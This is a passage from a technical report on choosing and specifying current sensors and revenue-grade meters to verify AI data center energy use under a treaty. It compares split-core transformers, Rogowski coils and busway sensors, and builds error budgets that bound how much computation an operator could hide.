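The international standard for current transformers, IEC 61869-2, sets limits on both kinds of error at several current levels. Manufacturers now sell split-core transformers in class 0.5 and the stricter class 0.5S, whose limits extend to much lower currents.

| Current, as a share of the rated value | Class 0.5S limits | Class 0.5 limits |
|---|---|---|
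| 1% | 1.5%, 90 minutes | None |
| 5% | 0.75%, 45 minutes | 1.5%, 90 minutes |
| 20% | 0.5%, 30 minutes | 0.75%, 45 minutes |
| 100% and 120% | 0.5%, 30 minutes | 0.5%, 30 minutes |

The extra range is useful in a data center with A and B feeds. The example 120 kW rack draws about 85 A on each feed, or 170 A on one feed if the other fails, so the verifier might choose transformers rated at 200 A. In normal operation, they would run at no more than about 42% of their rating. At that current, a class 0.5S transformer must keep its error within 0.5%, while class 0.5 allows nearly 0.7%, assuming linear interpolation between the points in the table.

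When the rack is idle, each feed might carry 17 A, or 8.5% of the rating. The percentage error limits are wider at this load, but the error in watts is smaller. For example, 1.5% of a 12 kW idle load is 180 W, while 0.5% of a 60 kW load is 300 W. The bound on hidden compute depends on the slack in watts, so accuracy at high load usually matters more.

Accuenergy's *Split-Core Current Transformers* lists one series in class 0.5S, for currents from 5 to 5,000 A depending on the model, and two others in class 0.5. The company's solid-core transformers go down to class 0.2. For another split-core series, Accuenergy's *AcuCT A Series Revenue Grade Split-Core Current Transformer Installation Guide* (2026) specifies a range of 5 to 120% of rated current, which is narrower than the 1 to 120% of class 0.5S. The label "revenue grade" is therefore not enough to establish the range over which a transformer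 is accurate, and an agreement should name the class and require a test certificate for each transformer.

Better split cores may be possible. Lesniewska calculated the errors of three split-core designs with the same steel, cross-section and path length as a solid ring. The simplest design, a rectangular core with its whole winding on one side, only reached class 0.5. Spreading the winding over two or four sides brought the calculated errors within class 0.2S, which allows 0.2% error from 20% of rated current upwards. However, the paper reports measured errors only for the solid ring. These agree well with its calculated errors, but they don't show how a split core behaves after years in a switchboard.

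Any accuracy class also assumes the core is properly closed. Accuenergy's guide tells installers to check that the core faces are clean, latch the core completely and center the conductor where practical. The latch has to stay closed for the life of the agreement, so it is one of the parts inspectors will most need to check.

### How a Rogowski coil works

A Rogowski coil avoids the problem of the air gap by having no magnetic core at all. It is a long, thin winding on a flexible strip, which an installer wraps around the conductor and joins with a clasp. Its output voltage depends on how quickly the current changes:

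$$u(t) = -M\,\frac{di}{dt}$$

$M$ is the mutual inductance, a constant that depends on the coil's geometry. For a smooth alternating current of size $I$ and frequency $f$, the size of the output is $2\pi f M I$. A coil that produces 100 mV at 1,000 A and 50 Hz has an $M$ of about 0.32 microhenries. The same coil would produce only 8.5 mV on a rack feed carrying 85 A.

To recover the current, the meter has to reverse the effect of the rate of change by adding up the voltage over time:

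$$i(t) = i(0) - \frac{1}{M}\int_0^t u(t')\,dt'$$

An integrator does this, either as an analog circuit or as software that processes digital samples. It also corrects the timing of the raw output, which is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the current. Without integration, a meter that used a fixed conversion factor would read 2% high if the supply frequency rose from 50 to 51 Hz.

The integrator adds up small errors along with the signal. With the coil above, a constant error of one microvolt would make the calculated current drift by 3.1 A every second. Practical integrators prevent this by filtering out very slow changes. A filter with a 0.5 Hz cutoff shifts the phase of a 50 Hz current by about 10 milliradians, or 34 minutes of arc, which is slightly more than class 0.5 allows at full current. The manufacturer can correct a constant shift, but the verifier needs to test the coil and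 its integrator together.

This filter hides slow changes in load on the GPU cable that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, but not on an AC feed, where those changes alter a current that already alternates 50 or 60 times a second.

### Position, neighboring cables and temperature

In theory, a perfectly even coil gives the same output wherever the conductor sits inside it, and doesn't respond to conductors outside it. Real coils are uneven, especially at the clasp, where the winding stops and restarts. *Dependence of mutual inductance of a precise Rogowski coil* (Ferković and Ilić, 2007) analyzes how uneven turns make the mutual inductance depend on the conductor's position.

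Power Electronic Measurements' *Positional accuracy and external currents* (2007) gives typical figures for one of the company's small coils, which has a loop 80 mm in circumference. Moving a thin conductor off center changed the reading by 1 to 2% in most positions, but lowered it by 5% next to the clasp. A thicker conductor would reduce the variation. Power Monitors, another supplier, advises keeping the clasp at least 38 mm from the conductor. It says that imperfect centering normally adds less than 0.5% error when the conductor is away from the clasp.

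A current outside the loop can be more troublesome. A 100 A current right beside the small coil could change its reading by up to 2 A in either direction. Suppose a similar coil measured a 170 A rack feed while touching a conductor that carried 850 A. At the same sensitivity, the outside current could add or subtract up to 17 A, or 10% of the feed's current. The effect falls quickly with distance, but inspectors would still have to record where the neighboring cables ran and make sure nobody moved them later.

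Independent tests confirm these errors and show that coils vary widely. Mingotti, Peretto and Tinarelli (2020), in *Effects of Multiple Influence Quantities on Rogowski-Coil-Type Current Transformers*, tested three coils from different manufacturers at 100 A. One was an unbroken ring in class 0.5, and the other two could open and had a claimed accuracy of ±1%. They tested each coil with the conductor at the center, bent over the coil, and against the inside edge. In a fourth arrangement, they added another conductor against the outside. They repeated every test at three frequencies and at 5, 22 and 40 °C, letting the equipment settle for eight hours at each temperature.

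At 50 Hz and 22 °C, the conductor's position hardly affected the unbroken ring. Of the two coils that could open, one exceeded its 1% limit when the conductor touched its edge, and the other exceeded the same limit when there was a conductor outside it. When a different temperature was combined with a poor position, all three coils exceeded their limits, and the unbroken ring's error reached roughly 3.5%, about seven times its limit. A warm electrical room could therefore cause errors that a test in a cool laboratory would miss.

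These results are changes from each coil's reading at 22 °C with a centered conductor, so they exclude any error in the coil's stated ratio, which can also be large. The measured ratios of the two coils that could open differed from their nominal values by about 5% and 2%, and the manufacturers had not supplied individual calibration factors. Teppan, Turpin and Beguin explain in *IEC 61869 Compliant Rogowski Coil for Volume Production* that a standard for these sensors provides for such a factor, which a memory chip in the connector can store.

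Phase displacement caused far less error. At 50 Hz, it never exceeded 1.42 milliradians (about 5 arcminutes) in any combination of position and temperature. A displacement that large would change the power reading by only 0.03% at a power factor of 0.98. But Mingotti and colleagues recorded the raw output without an integrator, so an installed system may have a larger phase displacement.

### What a better Rogowski coil can achieve

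A coil designed to reduce the clasp error performed much better. Teppan and colleagues at LEM, which makes the coil, describe how a small piece of ferrite (a magnetic ceramic) at the clasp channels the field past the place where the winding is uneven. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, tested a 175 mm diameter coil of this kind and found that moving the conductor changed its ratio error by at most 0.12%. LEM's earlier tests had found variation of around 0.5%, and the company thought it could reach class 0.5 by improving its winding process.

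PTB also tested the coil from 0.5% to 600% of its rated current. The error stayed nearly constant except at the lowest currents, where it changed slightly and PTB's own measurement uncertainty was 0.25%. A current transformer with an ordinary magnetic core is unlikely to match this range. A verifier could use the same coil on a busbar that is lightly loaded during construction and heavily loaded a year later.

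The weak signal is the main limitation at low currents. Electrical noise of 0.1 mV is 0.1% of a 100 mV signal, but more than 1% of the 8.5 mV signal from an 85 A feed. Random noise averages out of an energy total fairly well, but a steady signal picked up from the supply does not, because it has the same frequency as the current. Teppan and colleagues recommend a metal screen around the winding to reduce pickup from the voltage on the conductor. Short leads to the meter should also help.

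Rogowski coils are most attractive for large currents and cramped switchboards. A 3,480 A circuit often consists of several bars or cables in parallel, and the sensor has to enclose all of them. Accuenergy sells coils with openings of 106 to 368 mm that are thin enough to pass behind a busbar. Most have a stated accuracy of 1%, and one has 0.5%. The company's largest A Series split-core transformer, for currents up to 5,000 A, measures 215 × 185 × 45 mm and has an opening of 105 × 135 mm. Accuenergy's guide says transformers should fill no more than 75% of the wiring space, which could rule them out of a crowded panel.

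The split-core transformers in Accuenergy's A Series are rated for 600 V, so they are not suitable for bare conductors in medium-voltage switchgear. *Electromagnetic Simulation of Split-Core Current Transformer for Medium Voltage Applications* (Paudel, Siddharth and colleagues, 2018) describes a clamp-on design from ABB for medium-voltage circuits, with a target accuracy of only 1%.

### Sensors inside the busway

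A busway's housing usually leaves too little space around each bar for a clamp-on sensor, so manufacturers put sensors at the end feed, where supply cables connect to the busway, or in the tap-off boxes. One set of sensors at the end feed measures the whole run. Sensors in the tap-off boxes measure each rack separately but miss the power drawn through any box without sensors.

Starline, a busway brand owned by Legrand, sells monitors that are built into the feeds and tap-off boxes at the factory and calibrated to American revenue-grade standards, according to a product notice in Mission Critical Magazine. Legrand's *End Feed Metering* lists up to six current inputs, enough for two three-phase circuits, and versions for AC and DC. A verifier would need to confirm the DC version's voltage rating before using it on an 800 V system.

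ABB puts small current sensors beside the circuit breakers in tap-off boxes. An ABB application note lists 30 sensors for ten 32 A breakers. One control unit can read up to 96 sensors, and it displays voltage, power factor, harmonic distortion and energy as well as current. A 120 kW AI rack needs a much larger breaker, so an operator could not reuse this arrangement unchanged.

Published accuracy figures for busway metering tend to describe a standard rather than performance in use. The European data center standard EN 50600-2-2 requires voltage, current, power, energy and power factor to be accurate to 1%, according to ABB (2024). "Revenue grade" could mean anything from 0.2% to 1%, depending on the manufacturer's accuracy class. The verifier should ask whether the figure covers the current sensors or only the meter's electronics. A factory calibration of the complete box would be more useful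 than a published figure, because the conductor stays in a fixed position and nobody has to close a core around it on site.

Retrofits are harder. Starline's *Explore Critical Power Monitor Products* lists a standalone meter for both existing and new installations. The meter still needs current sensors and voltage connections, and the easiest place for them is usually on the cables that enter the end feed or leave a tap-off box. Sensors installed there are ordinary clamp-on sensors, with the errors described above. Replacing a tap-off box with a metered one interrupts that feed, though the rack can keep running on its other feed if the redundancy works.

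The main drawback of factory-fitted sensors for a treaty is that they belong to the operator. The verifier can't see inside a sealed box to check the turns ratio or the software, and the operator may be able to change the meter's settings. The parties could agree on a model before the site is built, let inspectors choose boxes at random from the supplier's stock, and check some of them against clamp-on sensors. At an existing site, the built-in meters would be better as a cross-check than as the verifier's only source of data.

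### Harmonics and fast load swings in AI halls

Server power supplies distort the current they draw by adding harmonics, which are extra currents at multiples of the supply frequency. *Review of Accuracy Assessment Methods for Current Transformers* (2025) explains that harmonics disproportionately increase the magnetizing current of a conventional core, which worsens both ratio error and phase displacement. It also warns that conventional tests may not reveal this because they use a current without harmonics. Even the thorough tests by Mingotti and colleagues used only currents without harmonics.

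Misreading harmonics should nevertheless have little effect on an energy total. Harmonics deliver real power only when the voltage is distorted at the same frequencies. If the voltage distortion is 5% and the current distortion is 10%, harmonics can account for at most about 0.5% of the power. A sensor that misread every harmonic current by 10% would then change the measured total by only about 0.05%. The more serious risk is that harmonics disturb the measurement of the main 50 or 60 Hz current. Testing a particular transformer with a distorted current would show whether it has this problem.

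Rogowski coils have no core to distort the signal, and they respond to much higher frequencies. A long cable can lower the resonant frequency of LEM's coils to below 200 kHz, but that is still thousands of times the supply frequency. Accuenergy's standard A Series transformers cover only 50 and 60 Hz, with special versions up to 400 Hz or 2 kHz. Because a coil's raw output is proportional to frequency, a harmonic at 250 Hz produces five times as much voltage per ampere as the 50 Hz current. The integrator has to reduce that voltage by the same factor, and its input must handle the larger voltage without clipping.

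Both types of clamp-on sensor should be able to measure the fast swings in AI workloads. When a 50 Hz current rises and falls once a second, the change adds small components at 49 and 51 Hz, and both types respond well at these frequencies. Even when the load jumps to full power within milliseconds, the current stays within the sensor's normal range. The review is more pessimistic about conventional transformers during sudden changes, mainly because of saturation, but that is a greater concern in short circuits than in ordinary training. No test described here used the current of a working AI hall, so a trial in one would be worthwhile before an agreement relied on either type.

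The electronics attached to a sensor can lose more information than the sensor itself. Accuenergy sells a Rogowski coil with a converter that reports the size of the current as a direct current of 4 to 20 milliamps. That signal no longer contains the alternating waveform, so the meter can't calculate real power from it. The converter may also smooth out the power swings that repeat with each training iteration. A verifier needs an output that preserves the waveform, even if the agreement allows it to receive only ten power readings a second.

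### Matching the sensor to the measurement

A class 0.5S split-core current transformer is usually the better clamp-on sensor for measuring total energy on a rack feed, or wherever else there is room for one. It produces a strong signal, and its accuracy class limits both phase displacement and ratio error, which is the error in the current's magnitude. But a ratio error of 0.5% would use up the suggested error target for the whole metering point, leaving no allowance for the meter and voltage connection.

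A Rogowski coil makes more sense around a large busbar, in a tight space, or where the current varies over an unusually wide range. For energy accounting, the verifier should choose a coil with a corrected clasp, keep the conductor centered with a rigid spacer, and calibrate the coil with its integrator at the temperature of the room. An ordinary coil is good enough to detect the iteration cadence.

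Fluxgate sensors are a third type of clamp-on sensor. Yokogawa's *Understanding Split Core Current Transformer Design, Operation, & Applications* lists one with an accuracy of 0.2% for currents up to 1,000 A and frequencies from DC to 300 kHz. Inspectors could carry such a sensor from site to site to check the permanent sensors, or use it temporarily on a DC circuit.

The table gives typical figures for products and tests described above. Even when a sensor can be fitted without disconnecting the conductor, fitting it with the power on may be unsafe, and Accuenergy tells installers to turn the power off where possible.

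| | Split-core current transformer | Rogowski coil | Factory-fitted busway sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5% at 20 to 120% of rated current in class 0.5S; much worse with a poorly closed joint | 0.5 to 1% as specified; several percent near the clasp or beside another conductor | 1% under EN 50600-2-2; some products claim revenue grade |
| Phase displacement | Up to 30 minutes at 20 to 120% of rated current in class 0.5S | Up to about 5 minutes in laboratory tests, before the integrator | Depends on the sensor inside; a calibration of the complete box should include it |
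| Usable range | 1 to 120% of rated current in class 0.5S | 0.5 to 600% of rated current in PTB's test | Depends on the rating of the feed or box |
| Bandwidth | 50 and 60 Hz as standard; up to 2 kHz in some models | From tens of hertz or less to around 200 kHz, depending on the coil and integrator | Depends on the sensor and meter |
| Size | 111 × 115 × 32 mm for a 51 mm square opening; 215 × 185 × 45 mm for up to 5,000 A | Thin flexible loop with an opening of 106 to 368 mm | No extra space outside the feed or tap-off box |
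| Need for an outage | No need to disconnect the conductor; power off where possible | No need to disconnect the conductor; power off where possible | None if already installed; replacing a box interrupts its feed |

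## Specifying a revenue-grade meter and comparing total error

A meter's class 0.2 rating covers only the meter, and the current sensors, voltage connection and room temperature add further errors. With good solid-core current transformers, the total error at full load is about 0.3% if the errors are unrelated and 0.7% if they all have the same sign. Billing-class split-core transformers raise those figures to about 0.6% and 1.1%. This difference has only a small effect on how much computation an operator could hide, so accuracy alone is a weak reason to open a circuit to install solid-core transformers.

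### What "revenue-grade" certifies

In North America, "revenue-grade" usually means a meter in one of the accuracy classes of C12.20, a standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Meters in classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 must read within 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the true value at full load. An agreement should no longer cite C12.20, because ANSI (2022) merged its content into the general metering code, C12.1. ANSI now lists C12.20 as historical and C12.1-2024 as its replacement.

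The limits are looser under other conditions. The oldest edition of C12.20, ANSI (1997), is out of date but shows how an accuracy class works. A class 0.2 meter for currents up to 20 A was allowed to deviate by up to 0.4% at very light load. Its reading could also change by up to 0.3% when the power factor fell from 1 to 0.5 at 10 A or more, and by up to 0.1% when the voltage moved by 10%. Most of these limits apply to changes from the meter's own reading under reference conditions, so the verifier also needs a calibration certificate showing how far each meter's reading is from the true value.

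Outside North America, the usual standard is IEC 62053-22, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Electricity metering equipment* (IEC, 2020) sets out classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The S means the accuracy limits extend down to 1% of the nominal current. This edition added a test for fast changes in load current, which is useful for metering AI loads, but the verifier should still check that the test includes swings about as fast as the workload's iterations. The 2022 American code has six tests for distorted currents, with different waveforms.

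IEC 62053-22 covers only type tests, which a laboratory does on samples of a design. It excludes systems of separate devices some distance apart and does not cover tampering. It also excludes meters designed for low-power sensors, such as Rogowski coils, if the laboratory tested the meter without the sensor. A class 0.2S label on a meter with Rogowski inputs may therefore cover none of the errors described in the previous section.

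A meter also needs one fewer measuring element than the circuit has wires (Blondel's theorem), so a busway with three live conductors and a neutral needs three. Some cheaper arrangements use two and assume that the voltages are balanced. An operator could exploit this by unbalancing the voltages, so a treaty meter should have three elements.

### Classes for solid-core transformers

North American standards limit a current transformer's total effect on measured power, whereas IEC 61869-2 sets separate limits for ratio error and phase displacement. The main American standard is IEEE C57.13, last revised in 2016. Canada's billing rules, ISED's *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers* (2016), use the same method and give the limits for the first three classes in the table.

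| Class | At full rated current | At low current |
|---|---|---|
| North American 0.15 | 0.15% of power | 0.3% at 5% of rated current |
| North American 0.3 | 0.3% of power | 0.6% at 10% of rated current |
| North American 0.6 | 0.6% of power | 1.2% at 10% of rated current |
| IEC 0.2S | 0.2% ratio, 10 minutes phase | 0.35% ratio, 15 minutes phase at 5% |
| IEC 0.2 | 0.2% ratio, 10 minutes phase | 0.75% ratio, 30 minutes phase at 5% |

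The North American limits apply when the current lags the voltage, with a power factor between 0.6 and 1. This could be a problem in a data center, because the capacitors in server power supplies can make the current lead at light load. A class 0.3 transformer may have a ratio error of 0.3% and a phase displacement of 15.6 minutes that partly cancel when the current lags but add when it leads. The total is 0.39% at a leading power factor of 0.98. At 10% of rated current, the class allows twice as much of each error, and the total is just over 1% at a leading power factor of 0.90. An agreement that uses these classes should therefore set a separate limit on phase displacement.

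A transformer also has to match its burden, which is the load that the meter and its leads place on the secondary winding. Suppose the meter is 30 m from a transformer with a 5 A output, connected by copper leads 2.5 mm² in cross-section. The leads have a total resistance of about 0.42 Ω, roughly ten times ISED's smallest standard burden for a 5 A output (0.04 Ω), so the verifier would need a transformer that keeps its class at about 0.5 Ω. Long leads are much easier to accommodate with a 1 A output, for which even one of the smaller standard burdens is 2.5 Ω. A burden can also be too small. Fortop's *Measurement accuracy* explains that the international limits apply between 25% and 100% of the burden on the transformer's nameplate, and a modern electronic meter with short leads may fall below 25%.

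ISED's specification for current transformers covers only solid-core devices, so a split-core transformer cannot get billing approval under it, however accurate it is. Sellers nevertheless call some split-core transformers revenue-grade. eGauge's *High-Accuracy AC Split-Core CTs (AccuCT)* lists a model in North American class 0.6 and international class 0.5S. The company claims 0.5% billing accuracy only when the customer uses the transformer with an eGauge meter. It also cites IEC 60044-1, which IEC (2012) replaced with IEC 61869-2. The test certificate an agreement requires should therefore cite the current standard and cover the combination of meter and transformer that inspectors will install.

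### Direct-connected and transformer-connected meters

A direct-connected meter carries the whole load current, while a transformer-connected meter receives only the small current from its current transformers, normally up to 1 or 5 A. ANSI's 1997 standard had current classes of 10 and 20 A, which suit transformer-connected meters, and classes of 100, 200 and 320 A for direct connection.

Direct connection removes the current transformer's error but warms the meter. The 1997 limits allowed a class 0.2 direct-connected meter's reading to change by 0.4% after an hour at full load, compared with 0.2% for a transformer-connected meter of the same class. IEC 62053-22 covers only transformer-connected meters, while direct-connected ones fall under IEC 62053-21, for which IEC (2020) lists classes 0.5, 1 and 2. A verifier that relies on IEC certificates therefore cannot specify a class 0.2 direct-connected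 meter.

A class 0.5 meter might still be good enough for a single rack feed. If voltage changes add 0.2% and room temperature adds 0.3%, the total error is about 0.6% when the errors are unrelated and 1.0% when they all have the same sign. That is close to the result for a class 0.2S meter with split-core transformers. But installing the meter requires cutting power to the feed, and the rack's supply from that feed then depends on the meter's terminals.

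### Building the error budget

The budget combines five errors: the current sensor's ratio error $\varepsilon_I$ and phase displacement $\delta$, the voltage error $\varepsilon_V$, the meter's own error $\varepsilon_M$, and the effect of temperature $\varepsilon_T$. On one phase, the true power is $VI\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle by which the current lags the voltage. If the sensor's output runs early by $\delta$, the lag looks smaller, and the meter records

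$$P_{\text{measured}} = V(1+\varepsilon_V)\; I(1+\varepsilon_I)\,\cos(\varphi-\delta)\,(1+\varepsilon_M)(1+\varepsilon_T)$$

Dividing the recorded cosine by the true one gives the $\delta\tan\varphi$ term used earlier for clamp-on sensors:

$$\frac{\cos(\varphi-\delta)}{\cos\varphi} = \cos\delta + \sin\delta\,\tan\varphi \approx 1 + \delta\tan\varphi$$

The approximation works because $\delta$ is small. For small errors, the products between them are negligible, so the total is

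$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \approx \varepsilon_I + \delta\tan\varphi + \varepsilon_V + \varepsilon_M + \varepsilon_T$$

For example, a phase displacement of 0.5 degrees is 0.00873 radians. At a power factor of 0.95, $\tan\varphi$ is 0.329 and the power error is 0.29%. At 0.99, $\tan\varphi$ is 0.142 and the error is 0.12%. Chauvin Arnoux Energy's *What is the accuracy of my measuring equipment* warns that a phase displacement of 20 minutes can add 1% to the power error. That is correct at a power factor of 0.5, but at the 0.98 typical of a busy AI rack, the same displacement adds only 0.12%.

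Adding the sizes of the error terms gives the worst-case total, in which every error has the same sign. If the errors are unrelated, the square root of the sum of their squares is a more realistic total. An operator that has measured the verifier's meters will know each meter's actual error, so the worst case is the safer figure for setting alarm thresholds.

### Three metering points compared

The table compares three sensors connected to the same class 0.2S meter on a 415 V feed. The solid-core transformers are class 0.2S and the split-core ones are class 0.5S. "Full load" means the sensor's rated current, and "10%" means 10% of that current. The power factor is 0.98 at full load and 0.90 at 10%, because server power supplies usually have a lower power factor when lightly loaded.

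The transformer errors are the limits of their accuracy classes, interpolated linearly at 10% load. The meter's error is 0.2% at full load and 0.3% at 10% load, to allow for the lower power factor. The meter needs no voltage transformer at 415 V, so the voltage row contains only the 0.1% by which its reading may change as the supply voltage varies. The temperature row assumes that the room is 10 °C warmer than the calibration laboratory and that the meter's reading changes by 0.01% per °C.

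The Rogowski figures are rougher. They assume a coil with 1% accuracy, a centered conductor with no others nearby, and a phase displacement of 15 arcminutes after the integrator. At 10% load, they include another 0.5% for steady electrical pickup of 0.05 mV on a 10 mV signal. The coil itself adds 0.2% to the temperature row. All values are percentages of the measured power.

| Source of error | Solid core, full load | Solid core, 10% | Split core, full load | Split core, 10% | Rogowski, full load | Rogowski, 10% |
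|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ratio | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Phase displacement | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Voltage | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Meter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total, worst case** | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.41 |
| **Total, unrelated errors** | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.58 |

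Chauvin Arnoux Energy gives a similar rule of thumb, in which a class 0.2 meter with a class 0.2 sensor has a combined uncertainty of 0.5%, and a class 0.5 meter with a class 0.5 sensor has 1%. The 0.5% figure falls between the two totals for the solid-core point.

The percentage errors are higher at 10% load, but the errors in watts, which determine β, are much smaller. If the sensors are rated at 200 A, full load is about 141 kW and 10% load is about 13 kW. With split-core transformers, the meter could be wrong by 820 W at full load and 120 W at 10% load if the errors are unrelated.

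With the split-core transformers at 10% load, phase displacement causes more than half a percent of error, almost as much as the ratio error. A solid core greatly reduces this, but only if its accuracy class covers low currents. Solid-core transformers in class 0.2, without the S, would have a total error of 0.78% at 10% load if the errors were unrelated, not much below the 0.93% of the class 0.5S split-core ones. Accuenergy's class 0.2 solid-core range goes up to 4,000 A. The company also sells a 0.15% model for up to 200 A, but its opening is only 20 mm across, so the buyer would have to check that a rack's supply cable fits through it.

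These budgets treat the three sensors at each point as having the same error. If their errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the split-core total at full load would fall from 0.58% to about 0.39%. But three transformers from one batch may well have errors in the same direction. This is especially likely for phase displacement, because a current transformer's output normally leads the current it measures.

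### Setting a limit for the whole metering point

An agreement could specify an accuracy class for each device, or it could limit the error of the whole metering point. Electricity companies do both. *General technical requirements for private measurement* (2023), from the Belgian grid operator Elia, specifies devices according to the power of the circuit.

| Power of the circuit | Example | Voltage transformer | Current transformer | Meter |
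|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MVA or more | Grid connection | 0.2 | 0.2S | 0.2S |
| 1 to 5 MVA | 2.5 MVA transformer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 kVA to 1 MVA | Rack feed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

(The meter classes are those for meters that record energy transfers.)

A grid connection also needs voltage transformers, because its voltage is too high to connect to a meter directly. Class 0.2 voltage transformers add errors of up to 0.2% in ratio and 10 minutes of arc in phase. With class 0.2S current transformers and a class 0.2S meter, the total error at full load is 0.38% if the errors are unrelated and 0.92% in the worst case. Only the difference between the phase displacements of the current and voltage transformers affects the power reading, so some of the phase error may cancel.

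Elia's rules are less strict for smaller circuits, where an error costs less money. That pattern does not suit a treaty. A class 1 meter with class 0.5 current transformers on a rack feed has a total error of at least 1.1%. If hundreds of rack meters share that error, the site total is off by the same percentage as if one meter at the grid connection had it.

British practice limits the error of the whole measurement. *Private Network Agreement Annex 7 TSR* (2017), part of a British metering contract, requires the overall error to stay "at all times" within limits set for three ranges of current, from 120% of the rated value down to 1%. This approach suits a treaty better because engineers can pair a better meter with a cheaper transformer, and inspectors still have one number to test.

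It also lets the parties correct for known errors. Elexon's *Code of Practice 2*, which covers circuits up to 100 MVA in Britain's electricity market, has provisions for transformer errors and for losses in power transformers and lines. If a laboratory finds that a current transformer reads 0.4% low at full load, the meter can add 0.4% back. The remaining error is the uncertainty of the laboratory's test, plus any change in the transformer since the test. But the correction factor is a setting inside the meter, so both parties would need to agree on it and prevent anyone from altering it.

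### Assuming the voltage

A verifier might prefer to measure only the current and assume the voltage, because this avoids connecting anything to live terminals. Suppose the voltage could be anywhere within 5% of its nominal value. Without a voltage signal, the meter can't measure the power factor either. If that is somewhere between 0.95 and 0.99, assuming 0.97 adds another 2.1%. With solid-core transformers, the worst-case total at full load is

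$$0.2 + 5 + 2.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 7.6\%$$

Replacing the solid-core transformers with Rogowski coils would raise the total error only to 8.6%, so a more accurate current sensor adds little if the voltage is unknown. The worst case is the relevant one because the operator controls the supply voltage and perhaps the power factor.

The verifier could measure the voltage at one point on a busway and send that measurement to the current sensors on all the racks. The voltage error would then be the voltage drop between that point and each rack. If the drop is unknown but no more than 1%, the total error with split-core transformers is about 1.2%, assuming the errors are independent. Most of the drop is proportional to the current, so software could correct for much of it.

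The voltage and current measurements would also have to be closely synchronized, because a delay between them has the same effect as a phase displacement. On a 50 Hz supply, a one-millisecond delay shifts the phase by 18 degrees, which could make the power reading 11% too low at a power factor of 0.98. Such a system would fall outside IEC 62053-22, so the parties would have to arrange their own accuracy tests.

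### Adding errors across many meters

If each of $N$ meters carries the same load and typically has an independent error of $s$, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically wrong by $s/\sqrt{N}$. A bias $b$ that affects all of the meters does not shrink. Together they give

$$\varepsilon_N = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}}$$

The table uses an independent error of 0.58%, the figure for split-core transformers at full load, and a shared bias of 0.2%.

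| Number of metering points | Independent error only | With a shared bias of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 0.61% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 160 (busways in the 100 MW example) | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 800 (rack feeds in the same example) | 0.02% | 0.20% |

Beyond a few dozen meters, adding more barely reduces the total error, because nearly all of it comes from the bias the meters share. On 80 MW of AI racks, a bias of up to 0.2% in either direction leaves 320 kW of slack, enough for one and a half of the example site's 200 kW racks.

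Calibration is the most obvious source of shared bias. If one laboratory tests every transformer against a reference that is 0.2% wrong, every correction factor will be wrong by the same amount. A warm room, a common firmware fault or a batch of similar cores can have the same effect. The verifier could send some sensors to a second laboratory and compare the results. IEC's *Instrument transformers* (2025), a joint standard with IEEE, covers how to evaluate the uncertainty of such tests, so an agreement could require both laboratories to follow it.

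Independent errors also stop canceling if the operator puts more load on the meters that read low. Suppose half of the meters read 0.5% high and the other half read 0.5% low. If every rack draws the same power, the total is exactly right. But if the operator runs the racks with low-reading meters at full power and the others at half power, the total is 0.17% too low. With the others at a tenth of full power, it is 0.41% too low, which is close to the 0.5% error of a single meter. Even if the calibration results were kept secret, an operator could identify the low-reading meters by checking them against accurate meters of its own.

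### What the extra accuracy is worth

The table below shows β calculated from the worst-case errors at full load. The calculations are original and use the same A100 measurements and assumptions as the earlier table of meter error.

| Metering point | Total error | β, declared work re-run | β, strongest checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-core transformers | 0.66% | 0.32 | 0.055 |
| Split-core transformers | 1.08% | 0.34 | 0.059 |
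| Rogowski coils | 1.69% | 0.37 | 0.065 |
| Solid-core transformers, voltage assumed | 7.6% | 0.66 | 0.12 |

If these results held for a facility with 10,000 such chips, replacing split-core transformers with solid-core ones would reduce the hidden work by the output of about 40 chips under the strongest checks, or about 200 chips if the verifier could only re-run the declared work. Measuring the voltage would reduce it by much more, about 700 chips under the strongest checks and 3,300 with re-running alone. A verifier that can request only a limited number of outages should therefore use them first for voltage connections that can't safely be made with the power on.

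None of the three sensors meets the ±0.5% target in the worst case. If the errors are unrelated, the solid-core point meets it and the split-core point narrowly misses. To meet the target in the worst case, the verifier could use North American class 0.15 transformers and a class 0.1 meter. With the same allowances for voltage and temperature, the total error would be 0.45% for a lagging current. But this would lower β only from 0.055 to 0.053 under the strongest checks, so an outage is hard to justify for that alone.

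Individual calibration can also close most of the gap between the two kinds of transformer. If a laboratory measured a split-core transformer's errors and the meter corrected them to within 0.2% and 10 arcminutes, its full-load total would match that of the solid-core point. The correction is valid only while the core stays closed exactly as it was during calibration, whereas a solid core has no joint that could move or be loosened. For a treaty, that stability is probably a better argument for inline installation than the 0.4-percentage-point reduction in worst-case error.

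## Installing with the power on or off

A clamp-on sensor goes around a conductor that stays connected, but fitting one usually still means switching off the circuit. The installer normally has to open a cabinet containing bare live metal and attach voltage leads to that metal. US safety rules allow such work with the power on only in narrow circumstances, and avoiding the cost of an outage doesn't qualify. In practice, choosing a clamp-on sensor over an inline meter mostly shortens the outage, from perhaps a full working day to a few hours. Where racks have A and B feeds, the chips can keep running while either device is installed.

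### When a clamp-on sensor needs no outage

An installer can fit a clamp-on sensor without an outage if they can reach a single insulated conductor without exposing live metal and the voltage signal is already available at a safe terminal. Few places in a data center meet both conditions.

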